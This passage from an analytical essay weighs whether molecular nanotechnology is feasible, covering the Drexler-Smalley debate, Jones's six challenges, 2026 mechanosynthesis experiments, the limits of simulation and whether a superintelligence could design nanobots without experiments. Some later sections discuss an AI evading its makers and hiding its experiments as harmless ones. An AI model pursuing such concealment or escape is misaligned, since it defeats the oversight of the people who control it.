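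Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, takes Drexler's side and explains that the usual proposal has a single probe, which holds one reactive fragment in the right place while the other atoms move according to the forces between them. Enzymes also work without a finger for each atom. In letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, Smalley accepted the example of enzymes but used it against Drexler, because the enzymes he knew worked in water. Drexler answered that his machines would rely on position rather than enzymes and water.

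The fat-fingers argument fails against a design with one probe. The sticky-fingers argument is better, because a tool has to bond to its fragment and later release it. When the arm pulls back, whether the fragment stays on the workpiece depends on the strength of the bonds and the direction of the pull. Stickiness can therefore make one tool fail and not another, so it is a problem of chemical design.

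Smalley's third objection was that a single assembler would need millions of years to make a tiny amount of anything. The figures in *Nanosystems* suggest, if anything, a longer time. A device that placed a million carbon atoms per second would take about 1.6 billion years to make one gram. To make a kilogram in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5,000 trillion such devices. If each had a million atoms, Drexler's 1990 estimate for an arm, they would together weigh only about a tenth of a gram. Their weight is no obstacle, but making so many of them is, which is why the plan depends on machines that build more machines.

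### Jones's six challenges

In 2005, Richard Jones put the objections into testable form in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, which gives a research task for each one. In the comments, he said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop these machines but would award $2 million for preliminary studies. Robert Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who had taken up Drexler's programme, answered a later article in which Jones raised some of the same objections. Jones quoted their answers and replied in 2009, in Soft Machines' *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*.

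The first challenge is that the surfaces of Drexler's machines might not keep their designed structure. Atoms at the surface of a solid have fewer neighbours than those inside, and they often rearrange themselves to form more bonds. Some very small pieces of diamond end up with a coat of graphite-like carbon. Drexler's gears and bearings would have a lot of surface and, often, strained bonds as well. Freitas and Merkle answered that most small diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms, such as hydrogen, cap the surface properly. Jones cited calculations in which particles 1.2 and 1.4 nm across rearranged themselves even at low temperatures, and said that nobody could know how other sizes and shapes would behave without calculations or experiments. Both sides could be right about different parts, but evidence about each part is missing.

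Soft Machines grants that *Nanosystems* has the right method for analyzing thermal noise but objects that Drexler applied it only to the tip of one positioning arm. In a machine, the mounts wobble as well. If an arm and its mount each had a stiffness of 10 N/m, the combination would have a stiffness of only 5 N/m, and the chance of failure in the earlier example would rise from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 2,000. Freitas and Merkle pointed out that diamond motors, unlike biological ones, do not need thermal noise to work. Jones agreed, but said this made the noise an unavoidable nuisance. The objection is about how hard it would be to make such machines work, and testing it would require simulating a whole mechanism with no part artificially held still.

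Friction is a difficulty for Drexler's machines, and some of the evidence needed to assess it is missing. Small machines have a large surface area relative to their volume, and many existing micromachines fail because their parts stick together. Jones reported that Drexler's estimates of sliding friction were much too low in the cases where he could compare them with detailed simulations. Freitas and Merkle replied that experimenters had observed superlubricity, in which friction almost disappears because the atoms of two rigid surfaces do not line up. Jones answered that small parts are less rigid than large blocks, so they may lose more of their energy of motion as heat.

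Even slight friction could be a serious problem at the power levels Drexler expects. According to figures reproduced by Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* describes motors that convert more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, or a million watts per cubic millimetre, and a cooling system that removes about 100 watts per cubic millimetre. If motors filled the space and ran at that rate, they could waste no more than one part in 10,000 of their power as heat. Engineers could spread the motors out or run them more slowly, so this limits performance but doesn't prove that the motors would fail.

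Jones's fourth challenge concerned the motor. Drexler's design resembles a Van de Graaff generator running in reverse, in which electric charge on the rim of a rotor pulls it around. Electrons charge the rotor by jumping a tiny gap, because surfaces that touched would probably stick. The current falls roughly tenfold for every extra 0.1 nm of gap, so the wobble of the parts matters here too. Jones called the idea ingenious but complained that *Nanosystems* gives only a broad outline and doesn't specify the materials. He wanted someone to work out the design atom by atom.

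The fifth challenge is how to let raw materials into the vacuum while keeping everything else out. Freitas and Merkle said that sealed housings would protect the gears of a medical robot. Jones compared this to a computer chip, which works in a dusty office because only electrical signals need to pass in and out. But a robot in the blood or a molecular factory would have to exchange molecules. Cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but Jones noted that these pumps are flexible and let some wrong ones through.

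In the factory described above, each device would use about five billion two-carbon molecules to make its share of a kilogram. If one molecule in a million were a contaminant, each device would encounter about 5,000 contaminants. A second, equally good filter that worked independently would reduce that to one for every 200 devices. Jones asks for a valve that keeps out oxygen and water with 100 percent efficiency, which is probably more than a factory with spare devices would need. But nobody had designed even a less perfect valve out of rigid parts, so evidence is missing here too.

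The last challenge is getting from present technology to the first factory. Freitas favoured building with scanning probe microscopes, which can move individual atoms, while Drexler preferred to start with soft molecular machines that work in water. Jones could not see how anyone would get from those to dry machines, but said it was hard to judge without a concrete proposal. Asked later how much progress there had been on all six challenges, he answered, "Not a great deal", according to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*. Simulation software had helped with the first three until about 2008, and he knew of no progress on the motor or the intake valve.

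Jones wrote in his reply to Freitas and Merkle that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility". He said in the Foresight Institute interview that shrinking mechanical engineering to the size of atoms will be much harder than many of Drexler's followers think.

### What the reviewers concluded

Institutions that reviewed the subject mostly found that evidence was missing. The US National Research Council's 2006 review, requested by Congress, devoted four pages to Drexler's kind of manufacturing. According to Open Philanthropy, the review committee had trouble evaluating his work because it was neither ordinary science, which seeks new knowledge, nor ordinary engineering, which is usually about things people can build more or less immediately. The committee declined to rely on his calculations and recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theoretical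 models.

The Royal Society was more dismissive in 2004, but it gave little support for its view. Its report discussed the idea on only two pages, which cited critical letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper that Drexler had co-written and the opinion of a Harvard chemist. Open Philanthropy's reviewer also thought those pages were mainly about assemblers, so it was unclear whether the criticism applied to factories.

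Open Philanthropy's brief review, which GiveWell dates to June 2015, found no consensus on feasibility. Its author disclosed that he had worked with Drexler, one of the five people he consulted. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another advocate, thought that with substantial investment and agreement on a path, people might within a decade develop a version of the technology that could change society. Jones, Moriarty and the neuroscientist and engineer Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. More than a decade has passed without such a factory, but researchers never agreed on a path, so this is weak evidence about whether the conditional forecast was right.

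### From moving atoms to making bonds

Very simple versions of the experiments that the National Research Council wanted had begun long before. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so moving the xenon atoms that spelled out IBM's initials involved little chemistry. During the 1990s, other researchers learned to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon with electrical pulses. In 2003, a group in Japan used only mechanical force to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface, and also put an atom into an empty site, breaking and making strong bonds.

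In the early 2000s, Freitas and Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration to build a molecular factory out of diamond. The computational physicist who writes as titotal told its history in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). The group planned first to demonstrate single mechanical reactions on diamond, then build complex structures, then run many such operations in parallel. It expected to finish all three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

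Nearly all of the group's published work was theoretical. One simulated tool held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and pressed the pair onto diamond. The first bonds formed easily, but when the tool pulled back, it usually took the carbon with it. The germanium tool failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. These simulations, run by Smalley's opponents, showed the "sticky fingers" problem he had described. In a later, more detailed simulation by the group, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising. The group also calculated that two of these tools would fuse if their tips met.

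The physicist Philip Moriarty led the only experimental team. He had criticized the plan in 2004, and his correspondence with its supporters led him to join. Work started in 2008, and after ten months his team had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. Diamond damages the microscope's tip, and repairing the tip means moving it to a piece of metal and back. The team changed to silicon, where they could repair the tip on the spot, and made a mechanical switch there, but they never placed carbon on diamond. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

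This was mainly a failure of the method for seeing and preparing diamond, so it counts against the group's schedule far more than against the possibility of the reactions. Titotal judged the research "fairly dead" and guessed that, at the current pace, molecular factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible. One reader of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* replied that two or three private companies were still working on the idea.

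### Mechanosynthesis in 2026

Since titotal judged the research nearly dead, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has released two preprints that make that verdict outdated. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors of both. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* connects the experiments to Freitas and Merkle's two decades of theoretical work on tools and on how reactions go wrong.

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a sharp needle moves over a flat surface, and a small current between them reveals the surface's atoms. The company's researchers reverse this arrangement by scattering tall molecules on a silicon wafer and moving a flat-ended silicon chip over them. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip, and it is also the tool. It has three legs that grip the wafer, a cage shaped like the smallest piece of diamond, a germanium atom on top and, above that, two carbon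 atoms capped by an iodine atom.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used these molecules to place carbon on silicon at 4 K. A covering of hydrogen kept the silicon from reacting. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms with electrical pulses to prepare a site, then removed the tool's iodine cap elsewhere. They lined up the tool with the site, switched off the voltage and brought the two together in steps of 0.05 nm. Once the two were close enough, a carbon atom bonded to the silicon. As the chip moved away, the bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the pair of carbon atoms settled across the site.

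The team placed nine pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X. They also pressed new pairs onto pairs already in place, which formed bonds between carbon atoms and produced chains of four. One sequence built two such chains side by side, and the researchers repeated each of its steps many times:

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
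| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, about 70 percent of attempts at the whole eight-atom structure would succeed. The researchers identified the products by comparing microscope images with simulations and by checking how each tool's images changed after it gave up its carbon, because they cannot see the bonds directly. This is good evidence, but both papers come from the company developing the method, and replication by another laboratory would strengthen it.

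In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon, without protective hydrogen. It deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Smalley's objection was about this kind of competition between bonds. The team calculated that breaking the carbon-germanium bond takes 5.213 electronvolts and breaking the carbon-silicon bond takes 5.184, a difference of less than 1 percent. Each of the three bonds holding the silicon atom in the surface is only about half as strong, and they can break one after another.

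The researchers then designed a tool to pull silicon out every time. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. Because the legs changed too, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the carbon atom, but the calculated bond strengths give good reason to credit it. Tools can stick to atoms, but chemists can sometimes control how, so Smalley's claim that the problem is unavoidable is wrong, at least for these reactions.

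The success at 77 K is encouraging because warming to room temperature (300 K) would only double the typical thermal displacement. But unwanted reactions speed up much more steeply with temperature than displacement grows, so nobody can infer from these results how the tools would perform at room temperature.

The error rates are still far from what a factory would need. Even 163 successes in 163 attempts are statistically consistent with a true failure rate of almost 2 percent. A machine could fail no more than about once in 1.4 million placements if it were to have an even chance of completing a million without a mistake. Correcting mistakes along the way would relax that requirement, and Blue and colleagues took a first step by removing stray silicon atoms that one operation had left on the surface. They removed about ten atoms in sequence with the improved tool, compared with about five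 operations with the first tool.

Cowie and colleagues also took a new image after every step of the approach, so a single placement took vastly longer than the millionth of a second that *Nanosystems* allows. They used a fresh tool for each pair of carbon atoms, whereas Drexler's factory would reload its tools. They made the tools by ordinary chemistry and positioned them with a microscope many millions of times larger than the product. The experiments address Jones's question about the path by showing that microscopes can carry out the basic chemical step. They included no motor, bearing or intake valve, so his questions about friction, power and contamination still need separate experiments.

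## How far calculation can replace experiment

Nobody has built the motor, bearing or intake valve that a molecular factory would need. To find out whether these parts would work, someone has to make them or calculate how they would behave. Step 4 of the advocates' argument assumes that a clever enough designer could rely mostly on calculation. Physicists have very accurate laws for atoms at ordinary temperatures, but small errors can grow, a calculation can be too long for any computer, and a designer can lack facts that the laws don't supply.

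### Errors that grow

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, reduces pinball to a ball that bounces without friction between three round posts. Each post has a radius of 2 centimetres and stands 5 centimetres from the next. If the player's aim is off by a tiny distance, the ball hits the curved post at a slightly different place, where the surface faces a slightly different way, and so it leaves at a different angle. By the next post, the error is at least five times as large (twice the gap divided by the radius). This happens again at every bounce:

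error after n bounces ≥ starting error × 5ⁿ

An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to make the ball miss a post it should have hit in the centre. Systems are called chaotic when small differences grow like this. The table shows how many bounces it takes for the error to reach a centimetre, for Heninger's posts and for an arrangement in which the error grows tenfold with each bounce.

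| Starting error | Error grows 5 times per bounce | Error grows 10 times per bounce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 bounces | 2 bounces |
| Width of an atom | 12 bounces | 8 bounces |
| A thousandth of that | 16 bounces | 11 bounces |

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more accurately lets us predict only three or four more bounces. Heninger's claim that quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more exactly than the width of an atom is too strict. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, the uncertainty principle would allow roughly ten million times more precision than that. The jiggling of atoms in the ball and posts is a more serious limit. But Heninger's conclusion hardly changes, because ten million times more precision would let us predict only about ten more bounces.

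More intelligence would not change this arithmetic, but a pinball player may not need to predict the bounces. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A reply in the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues more generally that intelligence is about steering events rather than predicting them all. Control is sometimes easier than prediction. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough can hold it upright, according to *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*. The same post objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to people, who live among chaotic systems and still make plans that work. To show that chaos would stop a superintelligence, a critic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities a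 planner could use.

Some things stay predictable even in a chaotic system. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's calculation, notes that the statistics of the motion may still be predictable. Drexler gives the example of a water pipe, which delivers water to the tap reliably even though nobody can predict the swirls inside it.

Heat knocks the arms in *Nanosystems* out of position, but their stiffness pulls them back, so the error doesn't grow from one movement to the next as it does in pinball. Chaos is therefore a weak objection to Drexler's factory. It is a better objection to claims to know in detail what a vast number of self-copying machines would do outdoors, among weather, living things and people.

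### Calculations that are too long

To apply quantum mechanics exactly to a molecule, a chemist has to treat all its electrons together, because each one repels the others. The most exact standard method starts from a set of orbitals, which are patterns that an electron can occupy, and includes every way of distributing the electrons among them. With 20 electrons and 20 orbitals there are about 34 billion arrangements, and with 40 of each there are about 2 × 10²². In 2024, researchers in Japan reported one of the largest such calculations, which included 1.3 trillion arrangements for propane, a molecule of 11 atoms, using only a very basic set of orbitals.

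Chemists therefore use approximations. The table shows roughly how the cost of each method grows with the number of electrons, N.

| Method | Growth in cost | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|
| All arrangements of the electrons | Exponential | About 560 billion times the work, going from 20 to 40 electrons |
| Coupled cluster, a common high-accuracy method | N⁷ | 128 times the work |
| Density functional theory | N³ | 8 times the work |
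| Force fields, which treat atoms as balls joined by springs | About N | Twice the work |

Density functional theory is the most widely used quantum method. It replaces the full description of the electrons with their density at each point in space. In principle the density is enough to give the exact energy, but nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists use approximate ones. The resulting error in the energy needed to start a reaction is often 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts. At room temperature, an error of 0.06 electronvolts changes the predicted speed of a reaction tenfold, and one of 0.18 a thousandfold.

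In a mechanosynthesis experiment on bare silicon, the calculated strengths of the two competing bonds differed by only 0.03 electronvolts. Calculation errors for two similar bonds partly cancel, but a difference that small is still hard to trust, so the researchers had to test the tool to learn how often it worked.

A reader commenting on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that better algorithms could remove much of this obstacle. People keep finding faster and more accurate methods, and a superintelligence might quickly find ones that would take people decades. The reader adds that a designer needs the most demanding calculations only for basic parts. Engineers simulate the movement of charge inside a transistor in detail, but when they design a circuit, they treat each transistor as a block with known behaviour. Recent progress supports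 the reader's argument. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported a formula for density functional theory that a neural network had learned from very accurate calculations. It cut the typical error in the energies of small molecules to about 0.04 electronvolts.

Another reader argues that an AI evading its makers would need enormous computing power to design nanotechnology, but would need nanotechnology to get that computing power. This is true only if the calculations have to be nearly exact. If approximations that take less computing power are accurate enough for most parts, existing data centres might suffice.

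### Systems with no shortcut

Chaos ruins predictions that start from imperfect data. Wolfram (2009), in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, describes a limit that would remain even with perfect data. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out how it ends with less work than following it step by step. A row of black and white cells can behave this way when each cell changes colour according to a fixed rule that depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours'. Some rules have a short formula that gives the pattern after a million steps, but for others nobody has found a way to avoid working through nearly every step.

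Wolfram conjectures that many natural processes are computationally as sophisticated as any computer or mind, so no intelligence could predict their outcomes faster than they unfold. He adds that there will always be "pockets of reducibility" where prediction is possible. He says engineers have so far worked within these pockets by building things one step at a time and keeping them simple enough to foresee the results. Anything that reliably serves a purpose must be predictable to some extent. For example, a clockmaker can predict what a clock will show in an hour without tracking its atoms.

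Wolfram expects future technology to come increasingly from searching through huge numbers of simple programs for ones that happen to do something useful, even if nobody can readily understand how they work. An AI that designed molecular machines this way would lose some of the predictability that lets engineers do without trials.

The investor Martin Casado, who once worked on physics simulations at a US nuclear weapons laboratory, draws a much stronger conclusion. In Cognitive Revolution's *AI Safety Regulations*, a 2024 podcast interview, he says, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." He argues that nobody has the computing power to follow a complicated system for long, even if they know all its rules. His example is a dense liquid lying on top of a lighter one. After decades of study, physicists know roughly what the mixing will look like, but not where each plume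 will go. He says he would change his mind if AI models could simulate such systems for longer than ordinary programs can.

His host, Nathan Labenz, replied that people get by without simulating the universe. They look at their surroundings and choose a sensible next step, and an AI might do the same but choose better. Casado answered that anything acting in the physical world has to simulate it, for example to know what happens when someone throws a rock at it. But people can catch a ball without calculating its path. A fielder who runs so that the ball seems to keep rising at a steady rate will arrive where it comes down.

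In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Liron Shapira says that Casado should think less about simulation and more about intelligence, which he describes as the ability to hit tiny, valuable targets in enormous spaces of possibilities. This explains why a designer doesn't need to predict everything, since one working design is enough. But anyone searching for a target needs a way to tell when they have found it. A chess program can check the rules to see whether it has won, but a designer of molecular machines has to either calculate whether a candidate works or build it. Shapira's answer therefore still depends on how far the calculation can be trusted.

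Weather forecasting has since partly tested Casado's view. In December 2024, Google DeepMind published GenCast, an AI model that beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of the measures tested. It produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while the conventional system needs hours on a supercomputer. Casado was therefore wrong, in this case, to say that AI is far less efficient than programs written for simulation. But GenCast learned from about 40 years of weather records, and it did not remove the limit of roughly two weeks on useful daily forecasts.

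### Facts that the laws don't supply

Casado is more convincing when he describes what went into the simulations he knew. Experimenters measured how strong a material was, or how much light it let through at a given temperature, and programmers used the results rather than deriving the material's behaviour from the laws of physics. Drexler says the same about engineering in *Radical Abundance*. Engineers look up the strength of a particular grade of steel, or pull on a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it.

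A designer can use these tables instead of running new experiments only because other people have already run the experiments behind them. There may be no table for a new kind of molecular part. Two calculations by American bomb designers show when missing facts make a prediction fail and when they don't.

In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction might spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the analysis in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate higher than they thought likely and compared the energy this would release with the energy the hot air would radiate away. Even in the worst case they considered, the losses were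 about 1.6 times the gains, so the reaction would die out. They were right that the atmosphere would not ignite, but they still wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb needed an actual figure for its yield. They expected 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Neutrons turn the lighter form, lithium-6, into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses. The designers expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons also split it, releasing tritium and more neutrons. A 50 percent safety margin would have allowed for only 9 megatons.

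The Bravo error came from omitting an important reaction, not from a failure of physical law. The designers had to add up everything that mattered. The atmospheric calculation succeeded because it only had to show that one quantity was smaller than another, so the physicists could use a pessimistic guess in place of a missing fact. It could also have been wrong if they had overlooked an important source of energy.

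Engineers can often avoid questions like Bravo's by choosing predictable designs. They use parts with measured properties, separate them so they don't affect each other, and seal them off from dirt and weather. Then they only need to show that stresses and temperatures stay below certain limits. Drexler's method relies on this freedom to choose designs. But people have usually needed experiments to discover which designs are predictable. The first reliable transistors, for example, took years of laboratory work.

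### Protein folding as the test case

Protein folding is a good test of how far calculation can go, because people argued about it long before anyone knew the answer. For decades, nobody could reliably work out a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. In 1999, Casado worked on an IBM project whose members thought they knew the forces well enough and lacked only a big enough computer. According to Cognitive Revolution, IBM built one, Blue Gene, but it differed from the machine originally planned. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research reported folding 12 small proteins by simulating the movement of their atoms on a computer it had designed for the purpose. The largest had 80 amino acids, and most natural proteins are much longer and fold more slowly.

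One commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* recalls being told in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve protein folding. The commenter replied only that it could do so for proteins chosen because they fold in an easily predictable way.

In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did much better than that with natural proteins, in a competition to predict structures that experimenters had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and a score above 90 is roughly as good as an experiment.

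AlphaFold doesn't simulate the folding. It works in roughly these steps:

1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species.
2. It looks for pairs of positions that tend to change together during evolution, a sign that the two may touch in the folded protein.
3. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it has learned from known structures, and calculates a position for each atom.
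4. It gives each part of the prediction a confidence score.

The network was trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which experimenters had been adding to since 1971. Producing them again would cost about $17 billion, at a common estimate of $100,000 per structure.

The sceptics of 2008 were badly wrong, which should caution anyone who calls a problem unsolvable because it involves many weak forces. The commenter fairly says that few of them would have predicted that an ordinary machine-learning system would solve natural proteins while a superintelligence would fail at easier, specially chosen ones. But the members of IBM's project were not right either, since AlphaFold relied on past experiments instead of deriving the shapes from the laws of physics. It showed that enough old experiments on the same kind of thing can replace many new ones. Chemists have no comparable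 collection of experiments on diamond-like machine parts. The mechanosynthesis preprints of 2026 report only hundreds of operations with a handful of tools. An advocate can answer that the path to those machines starts with proteins, for which the data already exist.

### What protein models can do now

AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, predicts, often accurately, how proteins fit together with one another, with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. Some objections to AlphaFold 2 are therefore out of date, including one reader's complaint about the nanobot post that researchers were nowhere near predicting how proteins fold when they interact.

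Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) found that AlphaFold 3 and similar programs were much worse at predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein when the molecule and its position were unlike anything in the training data. Masters and colleagues (2025) altered the part of a protein that binds a drug so that the drug should no longer fit there. The programs often put the drug in the same place anyway, which suggests that they had partly memorized examples instead of learning the physics. This weakness may be temporary. In February 2026, the drug company Isomorphic Labs reported that its new model was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test with unfamiliar molecules. It has not released the model, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

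Designing a new protein is harder than predicting the shape of an existing one, but it has also advanced quickly. BindCraft, published by Pacesa and colleagues in 2025, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 percent of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target, with an average of about 46 percent. A few years earlier, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find one that worked. Also in 2025, a team led by David Baker's laboratory in Seattle reported enzymes designed from scratch that split ester bonds, though these enzymes were still slower than many natural ones.

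In 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute went beyond single proteins and used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, with a well-studied natural virus as the template. Of the roughly 300 genomes they tested, 16 produced working viruses. This is impressive for a system of 11 genes that have to work together, but most of the designs failed, and the researchers had to test them in the lab to find out which ones worked.

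### New materials and the A-Lab

In materials science, researchers have disagreed even about which predictions succeeded. In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which should be stable. On the same day, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, an automated laboratory where robots mixed and heated powders, and software analysed the products with X-rays and selected the next experiment. The team reported that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

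Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds. The main cause was that the program choosing the targets assumed each metal atom has its own fixed place in the crystal. In many real crystals, two metals share the same places at random, especially after heating. The program therefore treated ordered versions of known, disordered compounds as new materials, and the A-Lab's software could not reliably tell the two apart.

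Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots made many products without human help that resembled their targets, so the dispute is mainly about whether the products were new and whether the analysis was reliable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) made a related criticism of GNoME, finding little evidence that its predictions were new, credible and useful all at once.

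A similar problem soon arose with MatterGen, a program that proposes materials with requested properties, which Microsoft researchers published in January 2025. They had made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and found that its resistance to compression was within 20 percent of the target. Juelsholt (2025) then pointed out that it appeared to be a disordered compound known since 1972 and already included in the program's training data. The prediction of its resistance to compression was still fairly good, but this result was not evidence that MatterGen could find new materials.

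Companies have responded by building more laboratories. Periodic Labs, whose founders include a leader of the GNoME project, raised $300 million in 2025 to connect AI models to automated experiments. That December, Google DeepMind said it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026. These investments suggest that the people developing the technology still expect to need many experiments, though they hope to run them much faster.

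### Could an AI get nanobots right the first time?

The 2023 post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* is about self-copying machines not based on life. It accepts that a superintelligence could learn from far less data than people need, but says the AI would still need some. Nobody knows enough about such machines to design one that works straight away. The AI would therefore need good laboratories to run experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

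An obvious objection is that some complex machines work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board, order the parts and have a good chance of success. The author replies that manufacturers have already tested those parts thoroughly, while no such parts exist for nanomachines. Evidence from the chip industry partly supports this reply. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14 percent of chip projects got a fully satisfactory chip from the first production run, even though engineers simulate their designs extensively. But the most common cause of failure was logic errors, which a more careful designer would make less often.

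The author also rejects the idea that the AI could simulate everything, because the calculations would take too long and many practical models in physics depend on experiments. One reader replies that simulations often don't need full detail, because good designs tend to work even if the details are slightly wrong. This is true of bridges, but it may be less true of a machine whose parts can react with each other, because a small mistake about the chemistry can destroy a part.

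An AI might start from existing life, which is already good at copying itself. The author agrees that this would help, but says the AI would still have to get cells to communicate with each other and with computers, which would take a great deal of research. This answer assumes that the machines have to stay in touch with the AI. It doesn't apply to the route Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which proteins would first build tougher tools. The lack of data about those tools is a more serious difficulty for that route.

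Finally, an AI might disguise its experiments as something harmless. The author thinks it would need measurements too specific to nanomachines for unrelated experiments to supply. Some readers disagree because they think a mind that makes very few mistakes could combine many weak clues in existing data. Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" takes this idea to an extreme. A historical example partly supports these readers. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within 30 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen had found sodium and iron in the Sun from dark lines in its light. That light had always reached the Earth, but to interpret the lines they had to heat the same elements in a laboratory and see which lines each produced.

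Another reader warns that small uncertainties add up when nobody can check the work along the way. Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins and each has a 46 percent chance of working, which is BindCraft's success rate. If the designer makes one version of each and assembles them untested, the chance that all ten work is about 1 in 2,400. A little testing can make up for much of the missing foresight. A designer who can test each protein separately needs only about 22 tests on average to find ten that work.

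An advocate can use the same numbers to argue that if the designer includes eight versions of every protein, and the failures do no harm, the chance of having at least one working version of all ten rises to about 93 percent. One reader similarly suggests that an AI would pursue several plans at once and build in alternatives. But redundancy helps this much only if the versions fail independently. If the same overlooked reaction makes all eight fail, the extra versions are useless. Failed parts in a molecular machine might also interfere with working ones.

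The author expects the argument to weaken over several decades if factories become more automated, robots more capable and nanomachines better understood, and perhaps if quantum computers make much better simulations possible. The author thinks that until then, people who controlled an AI could probably delay its nanobots by years. One reader suggests that the AI would need less knowledge in advance if it designed machines that learn and correct themselves after they are built. Such machines would still depend on trial and error, but they would run the experiments themselves.

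## What greater intelligence would add

A designer needs only modest foresight if each protein can be tested separately, but almost perfect foresight if nothing can be tested. Advocates expect a superintelligence to come much closer to perfect foresight than people do, and so to find a working design and get it built. This assumes both that a superintelligence can exist and that it could use its intelligence to control matter. There is much better evidence that one can exist than that it could control matter quickly.

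### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. People have used their brains to prove theorems, design aircraft and work out many of the laws of physics. If the brain is an ordinary physical system, the laws of nature permit general intelligence in a small object that runs at body temperature. Such an object can also be made, since human reproduction produces new brains.

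A superintelligence would have to go beyond the brain, just as a diamond factory would have to go beyond the cell, but the step from brain to superintelligence is shorter. If engineers built an AI only as able as one good scientist, they could copy it and run the copies on faster hardware. A thousand copies that each thought ten times as fast as a person would do 10,000 years of thinking in a year. There is room for such speeds because nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, and electrical signals in a wire travel more than a million times faster. An artificial mind could also be larger than a human brain, since it would not have to fit through a birth canal.

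Making more copies of an AI and running them faster might not be enough for every task. A thousand competent physicists in 1900 might have spent a long time improving the theory of the ether without arriving at relativity. Still, a large group of fast copies would outdo any single person at most intellectual work, and engineers could build it without inventing a new kind of mind.

Attaching a number to the claim makes it harder to assess. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. Enthusiasts have ranked successive AI models as a preschooler, a primary-school pupil and a clever teenager, but those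 grades measure something only if they lie on a single scale. An article in the magazine Persuasion goes further and calls intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty. The objection is a good one to Wang's figure, since nobody can say what a thousandth of that intelligence would be, but it is weak against superintelligence as such, because people can compare an AI with the best humans at one kind of work after another without a common unit.

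### The ceiling on computation

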